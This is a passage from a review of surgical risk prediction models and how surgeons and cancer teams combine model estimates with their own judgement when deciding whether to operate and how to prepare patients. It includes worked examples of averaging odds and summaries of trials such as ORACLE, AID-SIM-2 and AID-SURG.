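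Yang, Mullan and colleagues found five studies that combined clinicians' judgement with a risk score. On average, the combination raised the AUROC by 0.07 over clinicians alone and by 0.04 over the score alone. Only three of the five studies reported confidence intervals, and one tested its combined model on the same patients used to adjust it.

### What happens when clinicians see the model

Those studies used a formula to combine the surgeon's judgement with the model's estimate. In practice, a surgeon usually looks at the estimate and decides how much weight to give it.

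*Comparing Clinical Judgment with MySurgeryRisk Algorithm for Preoperative Risk Assessment* (Brennan and colleagues, 2018) is an early study of this by the University of Florida group. The non-randomised pilot used 150 clinical cases and involved 20 physicians at one academic hospital. The group expected physicians to estimate risk better after seeing MySurgeryRisk's estimates in a convenient form. It later cited the pilot as evidence that clinicians are only mediocre at estimating risk.

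In a follow-up, surgeons gave an estimate for each of 100 cases, saw the model's estimate and then gave another. *Performance of a Machine Learning Algorithm Using Electronic Health Record Data* reports AUROCs for eight complications, including these six:

| Complication | Surgeons before seeing the model | Model | Surgeons after seeing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood clot in a vein | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
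| Prolonged ventilation | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Delirium and other neurological complications | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Wound complication | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Kidney injury | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Cardiovascular complication | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.62 |

The surgeons' accuracy hardly changed after they saw the model's estimates. For blood clots, the model ranked patients far better than they did, yet their AUROC stayed at 0.60. With only 100 cases, the confidence intervals are wide, and the model's lead was statistically significant only for blood clots. But the surgeons' second set of results did not move towards the model's, which suggests they took little notice of it.

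Surgeons took more notice of POTTER, the phone app for emergency surgery. In a study that Yang, Mullan and colleagues reviewed, four surgeons estimated the risk of death from written summaries of 150 cases. Their AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.88 for the app. Seeing the app's estimates helped the surgeons rank the cases by risk more accurately, but the app alone still ranked them better.

*Effect of machine learning models on clinician prediction of postoperative complications* (2024) reports the largest randomised test, the Perioperative ORACLE trial. In the trial, 89 anaesthesiologists and nurse anaesthetists assessed 5,071 patients remotely from their electronic records. Each record was randomly assigned to be shown with or without a machine-learning prediction. *Protocol for the perioperative outcome risk assessment with computer learning enhancement* explains that the clinicians made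 their assessments early in the operation, so their estimates could not affect the decision to operate.

Clinicians' risk estimates were closer to the model's when they saw its predictions. The trial measured agreement using weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. A value of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. For death, kappa was 0.75 with the predictions and 0.62 without them. For kidney injury, it was 0.79 with them and 0.54 without.

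The model did not clearly improve clinicians' accuracy. The AUROC for death was 0.793 with the model and 0.780 without it. With only 98 deaths, the trial was too small to rule out a substantial improvement or decline in accuracy (the confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.070 to 0.097). Kidney injury was more common (450 patients), so that result is more informative. The AUROC was 0.734 with the model and 0.688 without it, and the confidence interval for the difference (−0.003 to 0.091) only just includes zero. The model probably helped clinicians predict kidney injury a little better.

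A 2026 trial by Chen, Tong and Deng in *npj Digital Medicine* found a clearer improvement. Twelve surgical oncologists predicted outcomes for patients whose bowel cancer had spread to the liver. Veeva's listing of the trial describes a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, which uses clinical, laboratory and genetic data to predict recurrence and death after surgery. Each surgeon assessed the same 166 past cases with and without the model, at least five weeks apart to allow time to forget the details. Because this crossed design compares each surgeon's own predictions for the same patients, differences in skill or case difficulty cannot explain the result.

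The surgeons' AUROC for predicting death within three years rose by 0.091 when they used the model. They also spent less time on each case (2.5 minutes, down from 3.0) and felt more confident. Junior and mid-level surgeons benefited most. The confidence interval for the gain in AUROC runs from 0.001 to 0.181, so the true benefit could be negligible. The trial did not test whether better predictions would have changed any decision to operate, because the patients had already been treated.

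### Why the results differ

A model can help clinicians most on tasks they do badly. The liver surgeons had to predict deaths up to three years ahead, and surgeons are generally poor at long-term prediction. But in the Florida follow-up, surgeons already had an AUROC of 0.92 for wound complications, so even an excellent model could have added little.

The model's accuracy also matters, and it can vary between outcomes, as it did in Istanbul. Surgeons who followed MySurgeryRisk for every outcome would have judged the risk of blood clots more accurately but the risk of cardiovascular complications less accurately. To know how much weight to give each estimate, they would have needed to see how accurate the model had been for that outcome at their hospital.

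The hardest difference to spot is in the information available to the model and the clinician. The ORACLE clinicians had not examined the patients but read the same kind of record that a machine-learning model uses, and even those who never saw the model's predictions agreed with them fairly closely. Combining two estimates based on the same record adds little. A surgeon who has watched the patient walk into clinic has information that is often missing from the record. In two of the heart surgery studies, surgeons' notes showed that their disagreements with the risk score usually arose because they had considered different facts.

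Unequal information can also make a model look better than it is. *LLM Augmented Intervenable Multimodal Adaptor for Post-operative Complication Prediction* (Pandey, Jawade and colleagues, 2026) compared a lung surgery model, MIRACLE, with surgeons who had an average of nearly 18 years' experience. In 200 test cases, the surgeons identified 44.9% of the patients who later had a complication, while wrongly flagging about 20% of the others. At the same rate of false alarms, the best version of MIRACLE identified 73.8%.

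But the surgeons had only the patients' clinical details, while MIRACLE also had 113 measurements from CT scans. With only the clinical details, the model identified 57.9%. More than half of its lead over the surgeons therefore came from the CT measurements and notes that a language model had added. Surgeons who could look at the scans, as they would in practice, might have narrowed the gap. Ordinary logistic regression also reached 73.8% when given the clinical details and the CT measurements.

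### Turning two estimates into one

Surgeons can make the comparison more useful by writing down their own estimate before they look at the model's. People tend to stay close to the first figure they see, which psychologists call anchoring. A surgeon who sees the model's 8% first may settle on 10% without realising that they would have estimated 20% from the patient's condition alone. The department can also use written estimates to check the surgeon's calibration later and give feedback. The MySurgeryRisk app stores surgeons' estimates from before and after they see the model's.

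Suppose a surgeon writes down a 20% risk of death within 30 days and the model then gives 8%. The simple average is 14%. Statisticians often average the logarithms of the odds instead, because on that scale doubling the odds counts equally whether the risk is low or high.

- The surgeon's odds are 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25, and the natural logarithm of 0.25 is −1.39.
- The model's odds are 0.08 / 0.92 = 0.087, and the logarithm is −2.44.
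- The average of the logarithms is −1.91, which corresponds to odds of 0.147.
- Converting back to a probability, 0.147 / 1.147 = 13%.

Another method is for the surgeon to treat the two estimates as separate pieces of evidence and work out how far each one justifies departing from the average risk. Suppose that 5% of patients who have this operation die.

- The starting odds are 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.0526.
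- The surgeon's odds of 0.25 are 4.75 times the starting odds. The model's odds of 0.087 are 1.65 times the starting odds.
- Applying both factors gives 0.0526 × 4.75 × 1.65 = 0.413.
- Converting back to a probability, 0.413 / 1.413 = 29%.

The result is higher than either estimate because both are above 5% and this method counts each as separate evidence of higher risk. That is right only if the two are independent, meaning that among patients who die, and among those who survive, knowing the surgeon's estimate does not help predict the model's. This is rarely true. If the surgeon and the model both gave a high figure because the patient has heart failure, the calculation counts the heart failure twice.

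The right answer depends on who knew what:

| What the surgeon and the model knew | Reasonable combined risk |
|---|---|
| The surgeon knew everything the model did, and more | 20% |
| The model had everything the surgeon knew, and more | 8% |
| Each had facts the other lacked, but they also shared many | No fixed answer; averaging gives 13% |
| They used entirely separate facts | 29% |

The first two rows assume that the estimate based on more information gives each fact the right weight. Averaging is a sensible default when the overlap between the facts is unknown, but it cannot give a result above the higher estimate. Asking why the estimates differ is more useful than any standard formula. If the surgeon is worried because the patient was breathless after crossing the room, and the model's estimate is high because of a kidney test that the surgeon missed, the risk may well be above 20%.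 If the surgeon's 20% includes a general feeling that the patient is old and the operation is big, the model's estimate probably accounts for those facts better, and the answer should be closer to 8%.

Averaging also does not correct bias. If a surgeon's records show that his estimates are usually about twice the actual death rate, he should correct his own figure first, just as the department would correct a model's. If his estimate is 20%, halving the odds from 0.25 to 0.125 lowers it to 11%. Averaging that with the model's 8% on the log-odds scale gives 9%.

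A joint statistical model solves both problems by using past outcomes to set the weight given to each estimate. Wong and colleagues published their full model. It starts with a log-odds of −6.403, adds 0.0403 for each percentage point of SORT risk, and then adds an amount that depends on the risk range the clinician chose. For the range from 10.1% to 50%, that amount is 4.156. If the clinician estimates a risk of 20% and SORT gives 8%, the total is −6.403 + 0.322 + 4.156 = −1.925, or a risk of 12.7%.

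This nearly matches the 13% from averaging, but only by coincidence. If the clinician had chosen the range from 5.1% to 10%, averaging would have given about 8%, but the formula gives 4.7%, which is lower than both estimates. Clinicians and SORT both overpredicted deaths in the study, and the formula corrects for this.

The combined risk depends heavily on the clinician's estimate. With SORT fixed at 8%, the combined risk runs from 0.2% when the clinician says under 1% to 26% when the clinician says over 50%. With the clinician's estimate fixed at 10.1% to 50%, increasing SORT from 2% to 20% raises the combined risk only from 10% to 19%. This is partly because every percentage point of SORT risk adds the same amount in the formula, so 2% counts as barely worse than 0.2%, although it is ten times as high. The formula also treats clinician estimates of 11% and 49% as the same.

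Few hospitals could build such a formula themselves, because deaths are rare. Wong and colleagues observed only 188 among 17,845 patients. They planned to add their formula to the free SORT website. As with any other model, a hospital should check the formula's calibration before using it.

Some tools let the surgeon adjust the result directly, but the size of the adjustment may be only weakly related to patients' outcomes. Wong and colleagues report that the American College of Surgeons developed the adjustment in its calculator by having 80 surgeons grade ten case scenarios. In MIRACLE, a language model writes a short note on why the patient is or isn't at high risk, and the surgeon can edit the note. The program then converts the new text into numbers and recalculates the risk. Surgeons can add almost any fact, but they can't know in advance how much a given sentence will change the estimate.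 Pandey and colleagues trained MIRACLE on notes that the language model had written, and did not measure whether surgeons' edits made its predictions more accurate.

### When the model already contains a clinician's judgement

The model's estimate may already include some of the surgeon's opinion. A hospital record contains facts about a patient and also clinicians' reactions to them. When a doctor suspects that something is wrong and orders a scan, the order goes into the record, and a model can learn that patients with such orders tend to do badly.

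Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, argue that a model that depends on doctors' test orders can mislead hospitals about what it can do. Such a model may have an excellent AUROC, and a hospital may then buy it to find patients whom nobody is worried about yet. But no one has ordered a scan for those patients, so the model lacks the information behind its high AUROC. That information can also be missing at a hospital whose doctors order fewer tests, or order them later.

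The usual checks miss this problem because developers look for information added to the record after the prediction, such as a discharge code. A scan order is already in the record when the model makes its estimate, so it passes.

Clinicians' actions can be surprisingly useful for prediction. Yang, Jiao and colleagues cite a study of about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models used only administrative data and the care team's activity, without blood tests, vital signs or notes. These models predicted almost as well as published models that used the full record. The early Epic Sepsis Model had an AUROC of 0.62 when researchers counted all the predictions it made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. The AUROC fell to 0.47, no better than chance, when they also excluded predictions made after the first sign that doctors were planning treatment. Excluding those predictions also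 changes the mix of patients, so the fall does not measure exactly how much the model depended on doctors' actions.

Not every model has this weakness. In a similar test at several hospitals, the AUROC of an updated version of the Epic model fell only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. Hospitals therefore need to test each model instead of assuming that all of them have the same weakness.

Yang, Jiao and colleagues write mainly about warnings that a patient is deteriorating, including after surgery, but their argument also applies to estimates made before an operation, which can draw on clinicians' judgements. The ASA class, for example, is a clinician's opinion. A heart scan before surgery may mean that someone was worried about the heart, and the choice of a smaller operation may mean that the surgeon doubted the patient could survive a bigger one. If a model has used these facts to reach 8%,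 the surgeon's 20% is even less independent of the model's estimate than it seems, and multiplying the two factors to get 29% is even harder to justify.

A model can reasonably use judgement as an input. Wong and colleagues' formula does so openly, and it suits a clinic where someone has already assessed the patient. It could not rank new referrals by who should see an anaesthetist first, because nobody has yet formed the opinion it needs. A model that takes the same opinion indirectly, from test orders, would still produce a percentage for every patient on the list, even though that opinion is missing.

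To test whether a model can identify at-risk patients before clinicians become concerned, Yang, Jiao and colleagues recommend measuring its accuracy only on predictions made before an observable sign of concern, such as the first relevant test order. A hospital can do this by running the model without showing anyone the results. If the AUROC falls close to 0.5, the model may still help to rank patients whom clinicians have already examined, but clinicians should not use it to decide whom to examine first.

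## Deciding whether to operate

Even when a surgeon's estimate of a patient's risk matches a model's, the decision whether to operate also depends on what would happen to the patient without surgery.

Suppose a man of 80 has a tumour that is gradually blocking his bowel. His risk of dying within a year is 12% with surgery and 30% without. Another man, aged 66, has a small aneurysm, a bulge in the main artery of the abdomen, which seldom bursts at that size. His risk is 3% with surgery and 2% without. Surgery lowers the tumour patient's risk by 18 percentage points and raises the aneurysm patient's by one, even though the tumour patient's risk with surgery is four times as high.

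Suppose a hospital has 100 patients like each of them and can follow one of four rules.

| Rule | Deaths among 100 tumour patients | Deaths among 100 aneurysm patients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operate on everyone | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Operate on nobody | 30 | 2 | 32 |
| Operate only if the risk with surgery is below 10% | 30 | 3 | 33 |
| Operate only if surgery lowers the risk | 12 | 2 | 14 |

Following the 10% threshold leads to more deaths than operating on nobody, because surgeons turn away all the patients whom surgery would help and operate on all those it would harm.

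The closer the two risks are, the more accurate the model has to be. If the tumour patient's true risk with surgery is 24%, double the estimate, he is still better off having the operation. But if the aneurysm patient's true risk with surgery is 1.5%, half the estimate, surgery becomes the safer choice for him.

Patients may want more from an operation than survival. Someone with a painful hip may gladly accept a risk of death one percentage point higher to walk again, while someone else may refuse an operation that would prolong their life in a nursing home. Models rarely help with these judgements. *Augmenting decision making in acute care surgery* (Lee, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 52 studies of machine-learning models for emergency surgery, trauma and surgical intensive care. About 60% of the studies predicted death, 31% predicted complications, and none predicted a patient-centred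 outcome such as quality of life.

### Estimating the risk without surgery

Surgical risk models are built on data from patients who had an operation, so they usually cannot estimate a patient's risk without one. *Human-Centered Development of an Explainable AI Framework for Real-Time Surgical Risk Surveillance* (Davidson, Ray and colleagues, 2025) reports how 20 surgeons and anaesthetists at a Florida teaching hospital responded to a prototype of the MySurgeryRisk program. One raised this problem and said "those tools can't help you" decide whether to operate. Participants also did not want the program to recommend for or against an operation.

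A surgeon could estimate the risk of death without surgery from the records of patients whom colleagues turned down, but those patients are often the frailest. If 30% of them died within a year, a fitter patient with the same tumour might have only a 15% risk without surgery. An operation with a 12% risk of death over the same year would then lower that patient's risk by 3 percentage points rather than 18. Randomised trials avoid this problem by assigning patients to surgery or no surgery at random, but many conditions have no such trial, and trials often exclude frail patients.

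The two figures must also cover the same period. Most of the danger from an operation comes in the first few weeks, while an untreated disease often kills later. Suppose the tumour patient's 12% includes an 8% risk of dying in the first 30 days, compared with 3% without surgery. Leaving the tumour alone then looks safer over the 30 days that the ACS calculator covers. The review *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (2026) advises surgeons to compare options on the same outcomes and to state the period.

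### Whether seeing an estimate changes the decision

*Surgeon Perception of Risk and Benefit in the Decision to Operate* shows how much surgeons' beliefs about operating and not operating matter. A national sample of 767 surgeons read four emergency cases in which the best treatment was uncertain: a bowel losing its blood supply, a bleeding gut, a bowel obstruction and appendicitis. For each case, they estimated the chances of serious complications and of recovery, with and without an operation, and then decided whether to recommend one.

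Their estimates for the same patient ranged from 4% or lower to 100%. Between 49% and 85% of the surgeons would operate, depending on the case. The table compares the likelihood of operating for surgeons with a low estimate (one standard deviation below the average) and those with a high one (one standard deviation above).

| What the surgeon estimated | Change in likelihood of operating, from low to high estimate |
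|---|---|
| Serious complications with surgery | −29.6 points |
| Recovery with surgery | +18.7 points |
| Serious complications without surgery | +32.7 points |
| Recovery without surgery | −32.6 points |

Surgeons' decisions depended at least as much on what they expected to happen without an operation as on the risk of operating. Together the four estimates explained 39% of the variation in decisions. Part of that link may arise because surgeons who already want to operate understate the risk.

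A risk calculator supplies only the first of these four estimates. In a companion trial, Sacks and colleagues randomly assigned surgeons to read written cases with or without estimates from the ACS calculator. Medical Xpress (2016) reported that surgeons who saw the estimates made predictions that were more accurate on average and varied less from surgeon to surgeon, but they were no more or less likely to recommend an operation. Sacks concluded that surgeons also need estimates of the risks and benefits of not operating.

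The calculator could have changed individual surgeons' decisions while leaving the overall share willing to operate about the same. If it lowered the risk estimates of surgeons who had guessed too high and raised those of surgeons who had guessed too low, some would have become keener to operate and others more reluctant. The trial is also ten years old, and surgeons deciding about a written case don't have to face the patient afterwards.

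Few later studies have tested the same question. The 2026 trial with liver surgeons measured their predictions but not their decisions. *A Step Toward a Global Consensus on Gastric Cancer Resectability* (2025) did examine decisions, but it used a chatbot's answers instead of a predicted risk. Surgeons answered questions about when to operate on stomach cancer, then answered them again after seeing ChatGPT-4o's answers. They moved towards more conservative choices that followed the guidelines, mostly in borderline cases, though not all the shifts were statistically significant. The share who distinguished between tumours that surgeons can technically remove and tumours they should remove barely changed, from 79.7% to 79.2%. The chatbot did not necessarily cause the shifts, because surgeons may become more cautious when they consider a question a second time.

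### Why surgeons consult calculators or ignore them

For *A Qualitative Study on Surgeon Perceptions of Risk Calculators*, Rosen, Bader and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 surgeons who take emergency calls at hospitals in one American health system. The interviewer began with emergency decisions in general, without mentioning calculators, so that the surgeons would not exaggerate how much they relied on them.

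Many surgeons said they rarely needed a risk calculator because the right treatment was clear, especially if the patient would probably die without surgery. If the calculator gave a risk of 30%, one surgeon asked, "what am I gonna do different?" A high figure could only make surgeons feel worse about an operation that had to go ahead. Some patients had also already made up their minds, whatever the risk.

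Other surgeons doubted the figures. They complained that calculators left out a patient's current physiology or history of cancer treatment, and that results for a population might not apply to an individual patient. Several had no time to use a calculator, and one said that opening an app never came up during a phone call with a resident about an emergency.

Ignoring the calculator makes sense when death without surgery is nearly certain, because the decision would be the same whether the risk was 30% or 50%. But one interviewee gave the surgeon's creed as "sometimes wrong, but never in doubt", and a surgeon's feeling of certainty is a weaker reason to ignore the calculator.

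Surgeons who had already decided whether to operate sometimes used a calculator to persuade the patient. One said that a calculator could "stack the deck against surgery". Another used calculators to talk older patients out of hernia repairs they did not need, and others used them to show frightened patients that an operation was safer than they thought. In Australia, some of the people Hewitt and colleagues interviewed calculated a score only when they already planned to advise against surgery or recommend palliative care, because they wanted "ammunition" for the conversation with the family. The Florida clinicians, who found typing in the data a burden, mostly used the ACS calculator to confirm their suspicion that a patient was high-risk.

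A surgeon who uses a calculator this way cannot correct many of his mistakes. If he calculates the risk only for patients he is worried about, he will not discover the one he wrongly thought was safe. And if he shows patients the result only when it supports his advice, they get a one-sided view even if every figure is accurate.

An estimate was more useful to surgeons who were undecided. One of the American surgeons consulted a calculator about once a month, for patients with many illnesses and more than one reasonable treatment. An estimate could also affect how an operation was done, or by whom, even when surgery was not in doubt. Another American surgeon said the result might affect whether to rejoin the bowel or bring it out through the skin as a colostomy, and some consultants in Hewitt and colleagues' study used a score to decide whether to operate themselves or let a registrar do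 it.

The American surgeons said their ideal calculator would show whether a particular patient would do better with or without surgery. They also wanted it to predict long-term results such as independence and return to work. All 20 surgeons knew the interviewer, and Rosen and colleagues recorded the surgeons' accounts of their practice but did not observe it.

### Sixteen simulated team meetings

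Cancer surgeons often settle whether to operate at a multidisciplinary team meeting. Bräuner, Bruun and colleagues (2026), in *User perceptions of machine learning models as decision support for colorectal cancer*, staged 16 such meetings at four bowel cancer centres in Denmark and Norway, in a study called AID-SIM-2. They used AID-SURG, which predicts death within a year of planned bowel cancer surgery and sorts patients into four groups:

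- group A, with a risk below 1%
- group B, from 1% to 5%
- group C, from 5% to 15%
- group D, above 15%.

The researchers chose 24 real patients who had undergone surgery at another centre at least a year earlier. They wanted difficult cases, so two thirds were in groups C and D. Each centre held four meetings in its usual room with its usual specialists and discussed six patients at each. In all, 28 clinicians took part. A researcher stood in for an absent specialist at five meetings.

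At each meeting, a team saw either the ordinary referral notes or a structured summary on a screen called MDT+, with or without the patient's AID-SURG risk group. The researchers rotated the patients so that all four centres discussed every patient, each with a different kind of information. This produced 96 decisions, and for each one the team also chose a risk group itself.

| What the team saw | Team's group matched the model's |
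|---|---|
| Notes only | 21 of 24 |
| Notes and AID-SURG group | 16 of 24 |
| Structured summary only | 20 of 24 |
| Structured summary and AID-SURG group | 20 of 24 |

The teams matched the model in 77 of the 96 decisions and differed from it by one group in the rest. They agreed with it on every patient in group A. In nine of the 19 disagreements, the model had put the patient in group D and the team chose group C.

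Teams' decisions matched the group the model assigned in 36 of 48 cases when they could see it and in 41 of 48 when they could not. The difference is too small to show that seeing the group made teams less likely to agree with it, particularly as four of the mismatches came from a single meeting. But there is no sign that teams simply copied the model's label.

The centres disagreed on treatment even when they agreed on risk. All four put two of the patients in group C, as the model did. For both patients, two centres recommended removing the right side of the colon and the other two recommended immunotherapy. Each centre made the same recommendation both times, although the kind of information it saw had changed. Local habits or access to the drugs probably explain the disagreement better than any difference over risk.

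For the sickest patients, the treatment a team recommended sometimes varied with the risk group it chose. The model placed one patient in group D. The two teams that could see this label chose group C and kept surgery open as an option. The two that could not see it chose group D, and one recommended palliative care and the other radiotherapy. This is only one case, but seeing a high-risk label did not stop the teams from considering surgery. All four centres put another patient in group D and still recommended an operation.

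### The patient who was bleeding

The team nearly decided against surgery for one woman, who had a continuously bleeding tumour in the caecum, the first part of the colon. She needed repeated transfusions, and even after one her haemoglobin was 4.3 mmol/L, little more than half the normal level. She also had several other illnesses and was not very active. All this put her in group D, and many of the team began to question whether to operate.

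Then one surgeon exclaimed, "But she is bleeding!" and most of the team changed their minds. Removing the tumour would stop the bleeding, which would probably improve her quality of life and her chance of survival. A colleague later questioned what reason there would have been to wait.

Low haemoglobin predicts death after surgery, so a model should include it. But this patient's tumour was causing her low haemoglobin and probably much of her inactivity. Both raised her risk with surgery, but they raised her risk without it even more. A surgical risk model estimates only the risk with surgery, so the operation looks worse as the tumour makes a patient sicker.

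Although Bräuner and colleagues present the case as an example of what the model can miss, the team may have put the patient in group D without the model's help. The colleague said the case came up in "the first simulation", and the first meeting in the study's sequence used notes alone. If this was that meeting, a risk group can distract clinicians from the benefit of surgery even when they assigned it themselves.

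### AI suggestions in live team meetings

AID-SURG estimates risk, and the team chooses the treatment. Researchers have also used language models, which suggest a treatment, in real meetings. Perez and colleagues did so in general medical oncology in 2026. Nikitaras, Tsoti and Pramateftakis (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer multidisciplinary decision-making*, report that after the AI's input the team refined its plan in 10.3% of cases, replaced it in 3.4% and kept it unchanged in the remaining 86% or so.

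These percentages show that AI can influence a live discussion, but they don't measure whether the new plans were better. They also cover cancer treatment in general, where the choice is often between drugs, so the effect on decisions to operate could be larger or smaller.

*Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* found a similarly small effect in 17 patients. The team made its decision as usual before seeing suggestions from two small language models running on the hospital's own computers, so the suggestions could not influence its initial judgement. It then improved its plan for one patient, after a model's suggestion drew attention to a follow-up examination that nobody had done. With so few patients, the true rate of improved plans could be anywhere from 0% to 29%. On whether to aim for a cure, one model's suggestions matched the team's decision in 16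 cases and the other's in only ten.

A language model's advice on surgery can depend heavily on what the surgeon has already concluded. Nikitaras and colleagues describe a study of 30 patients whose bowel cancer had spread to the liver. The AI's advice matched the team's in 66.7% of cases at first, and in 93.3% once the researchers told it whether surgeons could remove the tumours. That information determines much of the decision to operate, and the AI had not worked it out itself.

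Agreement with the team is a weak test, because the team may be wrong. In another study that Nikitaras and colleagues reviewed, researchers checked cases in which ChatGPT-4 and the team had recommended substantially different treatments. Before treatment began, the team's choice followed the German guideline in 94.1% of these cases, which suggests that the AI was usually wrong. That model is now several generations old. A more current answer may come from Sun Yat-Sen Memorial Hospital's *Large Language Models Assist in Tumor MDT*, a registered randomised trial of language models in cancer team meetings, with a planned enrolment of 60 and a start date of January 2026.

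### Undertreatment and consistency

After the simulations, Bräuner and colleagues interviewed ten surgeons and two oncologists. Some feared that a high predicted risk would lead teams to refuse operations they now offer. One expected "surgical undertreatment" because colleagues would worry too much, and another thought people would question the model less as they got used to it.

The fear is reasonable. The case of the bleeding patient shows how a team can focus on the danger of an operation and forget its purpose. Surgeons who believe an operation is risky are much less likely to recommend it, and some admit to using risk calculators mainly to argue against surgery. The tools also give a percentage for the harm of operating but none for the harm of waiting, which makes it easier to consider only one side of the decision.

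But tests so far have not found that predicted risks make surgeons refuse more operations. Sacks and colleagues found no change in willingness to operate, and the AID-SIM-2 teams tended to rate the sickest patients as less risky than the model did. Surgeons usually overestimate the risk of death, so a well-calibrated model should often make an operation look safer than they had assumed, which could lead to more surgery. *The utility of large language models in oncological multidisciplinary team meetings*, a 2026 review, lists overtreatment of frail patients among the weaknesses of language models.

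None of this rules out undertreatment. All 24 patients in AID-SIM-2 had already been accepted for surgery elsewhere, and the teams knew their decisions would not affect any patient. The clinicians who volunteered were probably keener on the model than most clinicians are. A tired team with a long list might move on to the next case because a patient is in group D.

The clinicians mainly hoped for more consistent decisions. One said that "depending on who attends the conference, the decisions may be completely different". Another complained that some colleagues let sympathy for a patient, such as one with a holiday home in Provence, affect the discussion. Several thought their own judgement was close to the model's but their colleagues' was not, so the model may have appealed to them partly as a way to persuade those colleagues.

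Variation between surgeons is a problem because when 49% would operate on a patient and 51% would not, the patient's treatment depends on who is on call. A shared estimate of surgical risk removes one cause of this variation, but surgeons may still disagree about immunotherapy or about what would happen without treatment. A shared estimate can also spread a mistake. Some surgeons judging separately would operate on the bleeding woman, but none will if every hospital refuses patients in group D.

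The case for consistency is much stronger when the risk group determines how to prepare a patient than when it determines who gets an operation. A patient wrongly refused an operation may die, while unnecessary preparation is a fairly small burden. AID-SURG was built to guide preparation, and a Danish hospital that used it this way reported fewer complications.

A team can keep the two uses apart by treating group D as a prompt for a longer discussion. Before looking at the label, members could write down what they expect to happen without surgery, then ask which of the patient's risk factors the operation would remove. In the bleeding woman's case, either step would probably have led the team to discuss the tumour without anyone having to insist.

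Hospitals also need a way to notice undertreatment. Surgical audits count deaths and complications after operations, so turning away high-risk patients makes a hospital's results look better. To find out whether those refusals were right, the hospital would have to record the predicted risk and the reason for each refusal, then check a year later how the patients fared.

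## Matching preparation and aftercare to predicted risk

Once a team has decided to operate, a predicted risk can help it choose how much extra care to give. Before the operation, the patient may need prehabilitation (exercise, nutrition and medical treatment to lower the risk) or a delay to treat a problem such as anaemia. A more senior surgeon or anaesthetist can take the case. Afterwards, the patient may need an intensive care bed or closer follow-up at home. No hospital can give every patient all of this, so staff need a rule for deciding which patients get which care.

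### From a percentage to a care plan

The case for giving most care to the patients at highest risk is that it prevents more complications. If prehabilitation prevented a third of serious complications, for example, it would prevent ten among 100 patients with a 30% risk but only two among 100 patients with a 6% risk.

The argument fails if the treatment works less well in sicker patients. Someone too breathless to train may gain little from an exercise programme. A 30% risk may also come mostly from the patient's age and the size of the operation, which exercise can't change.

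A risk estimate also doesn't show which of the patient's problems are worth treating. The developers of a later version of AID-SURG, the Danish bowel cancer model, warn surgeons not to interpret a factor's contribution to the estimate as a cause of the risk, according to MedPath's *The AIDPRO-CRC Trial*. One of the model's inputs is albumin, a blood protein. If it is low, the clinician still has to find out why. A dietitian can help if the patient eats badly, but removing the tumour may help more if the tumour is causing inflammation.

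Delaying an operation can do harm as well as good. Suppose four weeks of preparation would cut a man's risk of a serious complication from 30% to 20%, but his tumour might block the bowel while he waits. He would then need an emergency operation with a risk of 50%. If the chance of a blockage is 3%, his overall risk with the delay is 0.97 × 20% + 0.03 × 50% = 20.9%, so waiting is better. If his bowel is already narrow and the chance is 40%, his risk with the delay is 32%, so operating now is better. This leaves out the chance that the cancer spreads during the delay, which would count further against waiting.

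The predicted outcome should also fit the action it informs. The risk of death within 30 days is a reasonable guide to who needs an intensive care bed, but home visits would do more good for patients likely to be readmitted, who may not be those most likely to die.

### Sorting patients for preoperative assessment

Staff first have to find the patients who need preparation. The standard contract for English hospitals now requires them to sort waiting patients by risk and improve their health before surgery, according to *Development, external validation and integration into clinical workflow of machine learning models* (Kotzé, Lawton and Howell, 2025). Most of the work is still manual.

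The researchers linked a preoperative assessment program, Smart PreOp, to general practitioners' records. They then trained models to sort patients using only the planned procedure, demographic details such as age, and the medication list, because these are available electronically for every surgical patient in the UK.

One model predicts whether a patient is lower-risk, meaning in one of the two fittest classes of the ASA scale of general health. Kotzé and colleagues developed it on 110,732 patients at one hospital trust and tested it on 67,878 at another. The model identified 69% of the lower-risk patients, and 95% of the patients it labelled lower-risk were in fact lower-risk.

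If 700 of 1,000 waiting patients are lower-risk, the model would label about 508 as lower-risk, 483 of them correctly. Roughly half the list could then have a shorter assessment, including about 25 of the 300 higher-risk patients. Missing those 25 is tolerable if the shorter assessment is a phone call with a nurse who can refer patients on, but much less so if nobody examines them until the morning of surgery.

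The model probably doesn't miss patients at random. A man who hasn't seen a doctor for 20 years has an empty medication list, so he may look healthier than he is. A few questions about breathlessness and exercise would catch some of these people.

The second model predicts death within 30 days. It ranked patients well at the other trust, but its percentages were poorly calibrated there. A hospital could use it to decide whom to assess first, but would need to recalibrate it before booking beds for everyone above a fixed risk. Kotzé and colleagues have not yet studied whether either model improves care.

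### AID-SURG's four care packages

Zealand University Hospital in Denmark tied each level of predicted risk to a fixed package of care. Its researchers trained the AID-SURG model on registry data from 18,403 patients who had bowel cancer surgery and tested it on another 806. They then used it to plan care for 194 patients and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2025.

Each of the model's four risk groups has its own package of care, which becomes more intensive from group A (less than a 1% risk of death within a year) to group D (more than 15%). The packages include physical training and nutrition, and draw on the international PREHAB project, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Cancer patients experience fewer complications with help from artificial intelligence*. Staff also use the model's output to help plan treatment after the operation and decide who needs home visits.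 *Exploring colorectal cancer surgeons experiences of CDSS* (Clinch and Ebbesen, 2023) describes a programme that runs from before the operation until after the patient has gone home.

The later version keeps the same four groups, and MedPath describes in more detail how hospitals use it. All the treatments in the packages come from existing Danish and international guidelines. A coordinating nurse plans the preparation, which starts two or four weeks before the operation, depending on the group. Patients who need chemotherapy or radiotherapy before surgery must finish it before they start preparation. A surgeon who disagrees with the model can move the patient to another group but has to record the change. The developers state that surgeons should not use the model to decide whether to operate.

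Nikitaras and colleagues summarise the results for the 194 patients and for those who had standard care before the hospital introduced the model.

| Outcome | Standard care | AID-SURG and its packages |
|---|---|---|
| Serious complications | 28.0% | 19.1% |
| Medical complications | 37.3% | 23.7% |

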